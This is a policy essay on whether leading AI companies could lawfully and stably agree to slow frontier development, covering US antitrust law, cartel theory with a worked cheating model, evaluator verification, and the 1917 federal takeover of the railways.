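Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in Northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their lawyers say the coordination began with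 the July statement about competitive pressure.

The subscribers' biggest problem in their lawsuit is proving that the companies made an agreement. Musk didn't commit to anything by saying "Dario is right", and his later remark that research was unlikely to slow is evidence against an agreement. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work" helps the subscribers slightly more. But he meant the work of giving the public confidence in safety, and OpenAI's first promise was to let in evaluators, which it could do alone.

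OpenAI's November essay may help the defence. In it, Altman and Brockman complained that they were making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Companies in a working cartel would know what the others were doing. However, the complaint is self-serving evidence from a defendant.

The plaintiffs must also show harm, and they sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have affected their subscriptions much. They can now cite the later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company has attributed its delay to its own safety work. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since September. A judge would normally decide first whether the complaint describes a plausible agreement, and later whether the four plaintiffs can represent everyone else.

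A public proposal can draw antitrust action even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, acted against the marketing company Valassis after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war. Amodei has a much better defence than Valassis did, because he openly asked for the government's help and permission.

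### Cooperation that the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened, protects joint research, joint production and some work on technical standards. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a private plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages.

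The Act would cover a shared laboratory for research on controlling AI, but probably not a promise to slow down. It excludes most limits on what the partners sell or what other research they do, unless a limit is needed to protect the venture's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore fund a safety laboratory together, but the Act would not protect an agreement to train no larger model until the laboratory reported its findings.

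Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Madhavi Singh notes in ProMarket that during the Covid-19 pandemic the department issued several such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to collaborate on protective equipment and medicines. A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit unlikely, though the department can change its mind. The letter does not stop the states or private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

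Singh proposed a review for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive early access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Smaller security firms outside the group could complain that their rivals got a head start. Her example shows that companies can face antitrust risk without agreeing to slow anything down.

Felstead lists several forms that cooperation between labs could take. The legal risk rises roughly in this order:

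| Joint activity | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about attacks and flaws | Low risk if the companies leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot | Low risk on the same condition |
| Pooling researchers or computing power for safety work | The 1984 Act probably covers it |
| Writing a safety standard | Usually lawful if the process is fair and companies remain free to ignore it |
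| Giving selected partners exclusive access to a model | Excluded rivals may sue |
| Agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold | High risk without government approval |
| Agreeing on a general limit to the pace of progress | Very high risk without government approval |

The last two are the ones that Amodei's second step needs most.

### The bid for an exemption

In September, Amodei wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

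The phrase in that title comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

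Mondaq sets out the views of other current and former officials, who were more polite but equally reluctant. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on security was legal anyway.

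Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyber attacks, and his department is considering new guidance. But guidance on threats and flaws would mostly confirm what companies can already do. The officials have offered little that would help companies jointly limit progress, and an agency could not exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, because only Congress can create a new exemption.

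Kanter and Amodei also disagree about whether a company can in fact be as careful as it likes without losing its place. If it can, coordination is unnecessary and Kanter is right. Amodei thinks a careful company falls behind. According to The Business Times, he said in November that six weeks is a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His own company had chosen that delay, so companies can resist the pressure to some extent, but six weeks is much shorter than the year or two he would like to gain.

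Most antitrust experts seem to side with the officials. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance or quick business reviews. One contributor doubted, because of the engineers' case, that the agencies may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Another preferred regulation to any special treatment, arguing that the developers had already shown they could not be relied on to put safety first.

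### Agreements that the government sponsors

The strongest shield in existing law is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, one of the Act's permanent provisions, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. An agreement on pacing would have to pass through these steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
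2. An official chairs the meetings at which the companies draw up the agreement, with a full transcript.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the FTC, finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The government approves and publishes the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that keep to such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, unless they acted in order to break the antitrust laws. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

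Nobody has used an agreement under the Act to slow an industry down. Past agreements helped the government get more goods or services, such as protective equipment or shipping. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a pause to keep model weights from foreign spies or to stop attacks by runaway agents could plausibly qualify. A promise to limit the intelligence of future models would be harder to fit within that definition.

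The companies cannot start this procedure without the president, and Trump has dismissed the fear that AI will destroy humanity as a "HOAX". Ferguson and the attorney general would also have a role. If a later administration sponsored such an agreement at the companies' request, its officials would help write the terms and could refuse to approve them. That would give the government some functional control over the pace of AI development.

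Informal approval from the White House would not give the companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to hold up petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not grant it immunity, because Congress had laid down a procedure for approval. The September accord carries little antitrust risk, since each company promised to improve its own controls, but the president's signature would not protect a side agreement to train more slowly.

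### Could the leaders merge?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies above a certain size must notify the government before merging and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate or sue.

The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If five AI companies held 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a market (invented shares), the total would be 2,250. A merger of the two largest would raise it by 1,500 to 3,750. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800. A merger of the leaders would easily exceed both limits, although the companies would argue about how to define the market and whether to count Chinese and freely available models.

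Safety would also be a weak defence for a merger. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to allow an anticompetitive merger on the basis of "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". A failing company can sometimes merge with a rival, but that exception would not help the leading AI companies while investors are eager to fund them.

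This would complicate a promise that Felstead quotes from OpenAI's charter. The company said that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The promise was lawful, but keeping it would probably require a merger or an agreement not to compete, either of which the government or a customer could challenge.

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to full nationalisation than to a private merger with the same effect on competition. The Supreme Court held in *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service, because it is part of the government. Antitrust law would therefore be unlikely to prevent Congress from buying the leading companies and merging them into a federal agency. A single project with private shareholders would still need Congress to write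 an exemption into its charter.

### Asking the government together

Competitors may campaign together for a law that restricts their own industry, under a rule called the Noerr–Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 case, railway companies had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt road hauliers. In the 1965 case, large coal companies and a union had lobbied for higher minimum wages on some government contracts, allegedly to drive out smaller mines. The Court held that the antitrust laws did not forbid such lobbying, even if its purpose was to eliminate competition. One reason was that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government.

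Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore hire the same lobbyists and campaign for a licensing law, a compulsory pause or an antitrust exemption. They could even draft a bill for the government to buy all three companies. If Congress passed it, a competitor shut out by the law could not recover damages from the companies for lobbying for it. The subscribers' lawyers seem to have this doctrine in mind, since Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that their clients do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

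The protection has limits:

- **Pressure.** In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington refused new cases together until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court still ruled the boycott illegal, because the lawyers had used a restraint of trade to get the law they wanted. If all the frontier companies refused to supply the Pentagon until Congress passed a safety law, they would take a similar risk.
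- **Private standards.** In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep a plastic rival out of its model code. Many governments routinely adopted the code, but the association was not itself a government, so the doctrine did not protect the steel makers. A private body that set thresholds for superintelligence would have to guard against the same abuse.
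- **Sham petitions.** A company loses protection if it uses the process itself as a weapon, for example by filing baseless objections to delay a competitor's permit.
- **Sales to the government.** Courts disagree about whether the doctrine covers dealings with the government as a customer. A joint campaign for public ownership is safer than a joint demand for a particular purchase price.

The doctrine also protects only the request to Congress, so rivals who lobby together for a 90-day wait are not allowed to agree among themselves to start waiting before Congress acts. Each company can start on its own, as Anthropic plans to do with its 14-day trial, but the others may not follow.

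## Would an agreement between the leading companies hold?

A company that agrees to slow down gains most by secretly breaking the agreement while its rivals keep it. Every cartel has this problem, and it would be severe for frontier companies because outsiders can't see most of their work and a few months' head start is valuable. A narrow agreement about things everyone can observe, such as release dates, might well last, but a general limit on the pace of progress would probably break down unless somebody could inspect the companies and punish any that cheated.

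### Why cartels break

The classic account, Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), assumes that companies want to collude, because they earn most by acting together as a monopolist would, and asks why they often fail. A member who secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one who keeps to it, so the members need a way to detect cheating. If they detect it only slowly, they have to settle for a price not much above the competitive one, because a higher price would make cheating too tempting. By the same reasoning, AI companies that couldn't check on each other could agree to slow down only slightly.

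Cheating is hard to catch because it can look like bad luck. A company may lose customers because a rival is secretly cutting prices or just because it had a poor month. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may only be unlucky, but one who keeps losing at that rate for 1,000 rounds will conclude that the die is unfair. Frontier companies start few large training runs, so they would have much less evidence to go on than companies that sell to customers every day. If a rival's next model is surprisingly good, the rival may have broken the agreement, or its researchers may have had a clever idea.

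Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) showed that this uncertainty can interrupt cooperation even when nobody cheats. In their model, companies can't see each other's output, so they watch the market price. If it falls below a set level, they all compete freely for a fixed time before cooperating again. Sometimes the price falls only because customers are buying less. The companies know that nobody cheated, but they compete anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

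Their model assumes a stable industry whose members sell identical products and know one another's costs. Frontier AI is not such an industry, so false alarms could be common. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, an agreement would have a 54 per cent chance of getting through a year without one.

Real cartels last longer than the theory might suggest. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found an average life of about five years, although many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for a sample of international cartels from the 1990s. Such studies include many cartels that the authorities caught, and these may not be typical.

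Even so, the figures are encouraging for a pacing agreement, which might not need to last long. If companies halved their pace for two years, they would gain an extra year for safety work.

Levenstein and Suslow also found that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally. New competitors and changing conditions are bigger dangers, and frontier AI has plenty of both. Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may be as much a symptom of a cartel's failure as a cause of it. A pacing agreement might need to include compensation to persuade a company with a lead to give it up.

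### A worked example

A calculation shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose a company earns c in each period while everyone cooperates, d while it cheats undetected, and p once the agreement has collapsed. Its rivals take k periods to notice the cheating. The company values later earnings less than current ones, and δ (delta) is the weight it places on the next period. If δ is 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today.

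A company that always cooperates has earnings worth c/(1 − δ) today. A company that cheats earns d for k periods and p from then on, which is worth [d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

With the invented figures c = 10, d = 18 and p = 6, the right-hand side is 8/12, or 0.67. If rivals notice after one period, the company will keep its promise as long as δ is at least 0.67. If they need three periods, δ must be at least 0.87, because the company enjoys the higher earnings for longer and is punished later.

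Suppose each period brings a 20 per cent chance that the contest ends, perhaps because another developer has won, and that the company earns nothing afterwards. A patient company's δ of 0.95 then falls to 0.76 (0.95 × 0.8). That is high enough for the agreement to hold if rivals notice a breach after one period, but too low if they take three. The table shows what each choice is worth today.

| Situation | Cooperating | Cheating, if rivals notice after 1 period | Cheating, if rivals notice after 3 periods |
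|---|---|---|---|
| The contest goes on indefinitely (δ = 0.95) | 200 | 132 | 154 |
| 20% chance each period that it ends (δ = 0.76) | 42 | 37 | 53 |

Cheating pays only in the bottom right-hand corner, where detection is slow and the future is uncertain.

The calculation's most serious simplification is that a cheat loses its advantage when rivals find out. If the secret work put a company permanently ahead, it might earn 11 a period after the agreement collapsed, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, and it would then break its promise however patient it was. The calculation also assumes that rivals always catch a cheat in the end and never raise a false alarm. And the companies in it care only about earnings, so the risk of a disaster doesn't affect what they do.

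### How much could a cheat gain?

A company that secretly worked at full speed for four months while its rivals worked at half speed would gain two months on them. That is a large part of the gap between the leading American companies, which is usually a few months. Anthropic says it has already openly given up some of its lead. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thinks this probably erased much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

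Small gaps can also help an agreement, because close rivals can quickly punish a cheat by returning to full speed. That threat weakens if AI speeds up AI research, since a company with a slightly better model could use it to pull further ahead. In November METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei. If that is roughly right, the worked example understates the temptation to cheat.

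### What could rivals and evaluators see?

Rivals know about a new model on the day it comes out, but they can't see it while it is being trained. Although anyone can watch a data centre being built, outsiders can't see what its chips are computing.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks, but Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to go ahead. Smaller research projects have continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

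The company's 14-day wait before using a new model in research on future ones is just as hard to check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Safety work is exempt, and one experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities, so a company that wanted to cheat could label its capabilities research as safety work. Stigler described sellers cheating in a similar way, by keeping to the agreed price but giving customers better terms in some other way.

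A secret known to many people would be hard to keep, though. Stigler calculated that if each of n customers has a probability q of letting a secret discount slip, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 per cent, the chance of discovery is 63 per cent with 100 customers, and discovery is almost certain with 1,000. The same formula would apply to employees who knew about a forbidden training run, if each decided independently whether to talk. But they might talk months too late, and rivals would have to decide whether to believe them.

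*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators with an employee's access could check how many chips a training run uses, when staff start using a new model for research, and whether work labelled as safety research is actually safety research. They would find it harder to detect a new algorithm that achieves the same capability with less computing power, especially if the researchers kept it to themselves.

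Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while AI evaluators have no such authority behind them and some depend on the companies for money. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

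Companies also limit what evaluators can tell anyone else. Freedom Bunker says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November report. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect its methods, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have had to take METR's word. thezvi doubts that written risk reports would help much, because a company could satisfy the requirement without revealing its real risks. An evaluator could instead tell rivals only whether each company had complied. That would protect trade secrets, but every company would have to trust the evaluator.

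Everyone can see whether a company has kept a promise about releases, but such a promise would do little to slow research. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI say that both companies already have models far more capable than any they have released.

### Who would stay outside?

No pacing agreement exists, but the autumn of 2026 suggested which companies might find one hard to accept. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis had supported pacing in September. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. OpenAI says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

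Anthropic also launched new models on 22 September and 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, one of its product managers. She has a point, since a company can release a finished model and still delay training the next one. But rivals can see the releases and not the delay, so they have little reason to believe that anyone is slowing down.

Developers outside an agreement can gain more from it than the members do, because only the members have to hold back. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would overtake the Americans before the Americans had gained the extra year or two he wants.

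Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models in nearly every month of 2026. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, though a single index may overstate its ability. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. But nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so even a perfect agreement would leave the recent open models in use.

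### Do shareholders make it harder to slow down?

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to UA.News. The listing did not oblige its directors to develop AI as fast as possible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. American courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith. Shareholders who dislike a delay can't easily replace the board, because Anthropic's trust chooses most of its members.

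Shareholders can sell their shares, however. A falling share price makes it harder for a company to raise money for chips and to keep staff it pays partly in shares. Before listing, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock by the end of that day, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the delay.

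A stock market listing could make an agreement easier to keep in some respects. A company that misleads investors about its plans risks being sued, which makes its public statements more credible. Tech Trenches is scathing about Anthropic's motives but accepts that the company did delay something, because the delay was in the prospectus.

Raising money can also make a company more patient. Levenstein and Suslow found that changes in how heavily a firm discounted the future affected how long its cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. In the worked example, a company short of cash has a low δ and more reason to cheat. OpenAI may be closer to that position than Anthropic. Its losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, according to The American Conservative, and it has put off its own listing until 2027.

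### Would a merger work better?

Stigler called an outright merger the most comprehensive form of collusion. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, their shared owners would gain nothing when one half cheated the other. Teams might still compete for chips and credit, but managers could inspect their work and dismiss people who ignored instructions, powers that rival companies do not have over each other.

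Google, Meta and Moonshot would still be outside the merged company, which might race as hard as its two halves had if it feared them. A merger could also create new competitors. Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and researchers who disliked the merged company could do the same if investors would pay for their chips. A merger would therefore stop the two companies from cheating on each other, which only occasionally breaks up cartels, but it would not stop competition from outsiders, which Levenstein and Suslow found more dangerous.

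### Why companies would want the state to enforce it

An ordinary cartel punishes cheating with a price war, which hurts its members but benefits their customers. The equivalent punishment in a pacing agreement is a return to full-speed development, which the members were trying to prevent. They would do better to penalise the cheat and keep developing slowly themselves. But they could not ask a court to enforce a contract that broke antitrust law, and they have no power over companies that never signed.

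Amodei prefers legislation to a voluntary agreement because a government can inspect companies, fine one without releasing the others from their promises, and bind those that refuse to join. The American Conservative compares him to the US railway cartels that lobbied for a law making companies publish their rates. Once the rates were public, no member could secretly offer a discount.

A merged company would not need the government to stop members from cheating, but it would want the government to restrain outsiders through licences at home and export controls abroad. The public would probably also want someone to oversee the monopoly. A regulator with inspectors, fines and a veto over training runs could do all of this without public ownership, although that would give the state considerable functional control.

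### Could companies restrain themselves?

Someone who thinks that a race could end in catastrophe has much less to gain by secretly winning it, and so sacrifices less by slowing down than the argument so far has assumed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. In the worked example, this fear lowers p, because the collapse of the agreement brings danger as well as lower earnings. If p falls from 6 to −6, δ has to be only 0.33 when rivals notice after one period and 0.69 when they take three. A company with a δ of 0.76 would keep its promise in both cases.

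The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence that companies will hold back without an agreement. Amodei thinks good practices also spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

Fear restrains an industry only if nearly everyone in it fears the same thing. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated will carry on, and frightened ones may race too if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Amodei wants to slow down, but he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first pledged to slow down in June, but only if every rival did the same. Scientific American reported that the company planned to meet rivals, researchers and governments to find out whether a coordinated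 slowdown could work in practice.

Liability could restrain companies whose leaders are not afraid. A company that must pay for the harm its carelessness causes has a reason to take care whatever its rivals do, and nobody has to police an agreement. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep the threat of liability, but think it is not enough on its own. A court can collect only what a company owns, and the worst accidents could cost far more. A company close to bankruptcy would have little left to lose, and a developer in China might never appear in an American court.

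## Have companies ever brought about state control of their own industry?

American companies have often asked the state to help run their industries, usually by enforcing rules against rivals, but they have seldom asked it to take over. The railways came closest when they agreed in April 1917 to operate as one system, and by the end of December they were under federal control. This is weak evidence that consolidation leads to state control, because the government had asked the railways to combine and the war might well have led to federal control anyway.

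### What the railways wanted from Washington

In the 1870s, rival railways formed pools, which were agreements to divide traffic or revenue. Members undermined the pools by giving large customers secret discounts, called rebates. In December 1878, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban both pools and rebates. According to *The Progressive Era* (Mises Institute), by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, the railways welcomed the ban on rebates and objected mainly to the ban on pools. Albert Fink, who spoke for them in the Senate in 1879, wanted pools to be legal and enforced under a federal railway commission. Rothbard had political reasons to stress such evidence, but Fink was clearly asking the state to enforce a cartel's agreements.

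Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 but banned pools. After that the railways supported some federal powers and fought others. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, recounts that in 1903 Congress passed a stronger law against rebates at the railways' request, which stopped them from cheating one another. Three years later the railways campaigned hard against a law that let the Commission set rates, but Congress passed it.

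### The voluntary board of 1917

The government began organising the railways for the war before the United States joined it. In 1915 the Army's quartermaster-general suggested that the railways form a committee to help move troops, and the committee worked well when the militia went to the Mexican border in June 1916. That August, more than seven months before the railways combined, Congress gave the president the power to take over any transport system in wartime.

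Congress declared war on 6 April 1917. The Council of National Defense, a body of six cabinet members, then asked Daniel Willard, president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, to call on the railway companies to organise themselves. On 11 April nearly 700 railway executives pledged in Washington to merge "all their merely individual and competitive activities" until the war ended. They put a committee of five railway leaders, the Railroads' War Board, in charge.

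The Board achieved a good deal. Dixon reports that it pooled coal shipments at ports, sent trains of empty boxcars wherever shippers needed them and cut passenger services by about 25 million train-miles a year. It also persuaded customers to load freight cars to 10 per cent above their marked capacity. By December the railways had moved nearly 1.9 million troops.

These gains did not last through the autumn. Financial History (2024) reports that only 60,000 freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports by July, and that the shortage of empty cars had fallen to 33,000. By early November, more than 180,000 loaded cars were waiting at the ports and the shortage had passed 148,000. Customers had started to hoard empty cars because they feared they would not get them when needed.

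### Why joint operation failed

Each railway had promised to obey the Board but kept its own customers and accounts, so a company that sent traffic over a rival's less crowded line lost the revenue. The rival could not lawfully agree to share the proceeds, because the law banned such pooling. The railways had no compensation plan of the kind that Levenstein and Suslow found in longer-lasting cartels.

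The Board waited until 24 November to order the railways east of Chicago to pool their facilities regardless of who owned them. Dixon finds the delay amazing, given what the companies had promised in April, but he thinks the Board probably moved as fast as its members would allow.

One part of the government had asked the railways to act as a single system, but antitrust law gave them a reason for caution. The Justice Department watched them during 1917 and asked how far their agreements went. According to *The Great Railroad War*, Railway Age's review of a book by the historian Rudolph Daniels, the Board asked Attorney General Thomas Gregory to promise not to prosecute railways for pooling. Gregory would not promise this, and answered that he would uphold the law while it remained in force.

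Dixon argues that Congress could have suspended the antitrust law for the railways, and that they might then have handled the traffic fairly well. But permission to pool would not have solved their other problems. They needed money, and Financial History reports that in April they had asked the Commission for an average 15 per cent rise in freight rates, with little success. Investors were buying war bonds, locomotives were going to Europe, and railway workers wanted higher wages to match rising prices.

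Officials added to the congestion. They attached priority tags to government freight so freely that at times more than 80 per cent of all rail freight had priority. The Army and Navy had also taken many coastal ships, whose cargoes moved to the railways, and the winter was exceptionally severe. Most of the trouble was in the East, and there was no congestion west of Chicago, where the same companies faced the same antitrust law.

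On 5 December the Commission told Congress that either the companies or the president could unify the railways. The Commoner's *Interstate Commerce Commission's Report* adds that the Commission also wanted Congress to suspend the antitrust and anti-pooling laws and lend the railways money. One commissioner, Charles McChord, argued that any voluntary plan would fail.

Accounts differ on whether the railway companies wanted the takeover. Railway Age, following Daniels, reports that the Board and railway managers appealed to the government to run the railways as one system. Dixon writes that the Board was still setting up its own central control of traffic when the president acted. Many executives may have wanted federal money and legal protection but not federal managers. Either way, the government already had the power to take over without their consent.

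### The takeover and the formula for paying owners

President Woodrow Wilson issued his proclamation on 26 December 1917, and the government took possession of the railways at noon two days later. The United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919) reprints his explanation. He praised the Board but said it had no power to compensate railways that lost earnings by following its orders. He also wanted to stop railway borrowing from competing with government borrowing.

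The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of the railways. Wilson's proclamation left boards, officers and employees in place until McAdoo decided otherwise. McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and chose experienced railway managers to run them. He told them to set aside their loyalty to their old companies. He could now send freight by the quickest route, regardless of which company owned the track.

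The Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918 set the terms of payment. Each company could receive an annual sum of up to its average operating income for the three years that ended on 30 June 1917:

Maximum annual payment = (income in year 1 + income in year 2 + income in year 3) ÷ 3

A railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million could therefore get a steady $10 million a year, while the government took the risk on what its lines earned under federal control. If they earned $13 million, the government kept the extra $3 million, and if they earned only $6 million, it had to make up the missing $4 million.

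The Act also provided that the government would return each railway in substantially as good repair as before it took control. A company needed the president's approval to raise its regular dividend. A company that disputed its payment could receive up to 90 per cent of the estimated sum and pursue the rest before referees and then in court. Congress set aside $500 million to cover costs, and limited federal control to the war and at most 21 months after the exchange of peace treaty ratifications.

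The Act contains no general suspension of antitrust law, although Financial History states that it suspended all antitrust laws. Railways remained subject to existing law except where it conflicted with the Act or the president's orders, and antitrust cases already in court continued. McAdoo could combine the railways' operations because he was acting for the government. His authority did not make it lawful for the railways' owners to do the same by private agreement.

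### What federal control achieved and cost

Federal operation had a mixed record. The average load per freight car rose from 27.0 tons in 1917 to 29.1 in 1918, but the average distance a car travelled each day fell from 26.1 miles to 24.9, according to figures Dixon took from the railways' research bureau. Dixon credits the Board's earlier campaign for much of the improvement in loading. He judges the first year of federal control necessary and on the whole a success. He considers the second year, after the fighting had stopped, unsatisfactory because everyone was waiting for federal control to end.

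The owners and the government quarrelled throughout. The standard contract was not ready until late October 1918, ten months after the takeover, and many companies never signed one. The worst dispute was over new equipment. The government ordered 100,000 freight cars and about 2,000 locomotives, then assigned them to companies that had to pay for them but often said they did not need them.

Dixon estimated that temporary control of the railways cost the government at least $1.85 billion in total. That includes about $668 million for the six months after the railways returned to private management, when the government still guaranteed the income of most large railways.

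McAdoo wanted the government to keep the railways for another five years because he doubted that private owners would make the needed investments, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. The railway unions supported the Plumb Plan, under which the public would have bought the lines. Congress instead passed the *Transportation Act of 1920*, which ended federal control on 1 March 1920, 26 months after it began. The Act kept the president's power to take over transport in a future war.

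But it didn't restore the old relationship. The Commission gained powers over minimum rates, mergers and new issues of shares and bonds. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* explains that railways could now share facilities and make traffic agreements that antitrust law had forbidden. They could also pool with the Commission's approval, which was similar to what Fink had asked for 41 years earlier.

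The government left the railways under private management throughout the Second World War, except for three weeks around New Year 1944, when the Army took possession during a labour dispute. Railway Age's reviewer, who had spent 40 years in railway public relations, notes that the railways carried more troops and supplies than in the First World War, with fewer cars and less congestion. But traffic in the second war went to both coasts instead of mainly to the Atlantic ports, so private management does not explain the whole difference.

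### AT&T's search for a regulated monopoly

The telephone company AT&T asked for regulation long before the government took control of it. Its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies appeared. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, bought competitors and argued that one company should provide a single national service. In the annual report for that year, he accepted that a company without competition should face public control, provided the control was fair and well informed. Regulation would protect customers from the monopoly, but it could also help AT&T by limiting competition and the risk of antitrust lawsuits.

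The Justice Department was less accommodating at first. In December 1913, well before it became a regulated monopoly, AT&T responded to the threat of an antitrust case by promising to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without approval and let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines.

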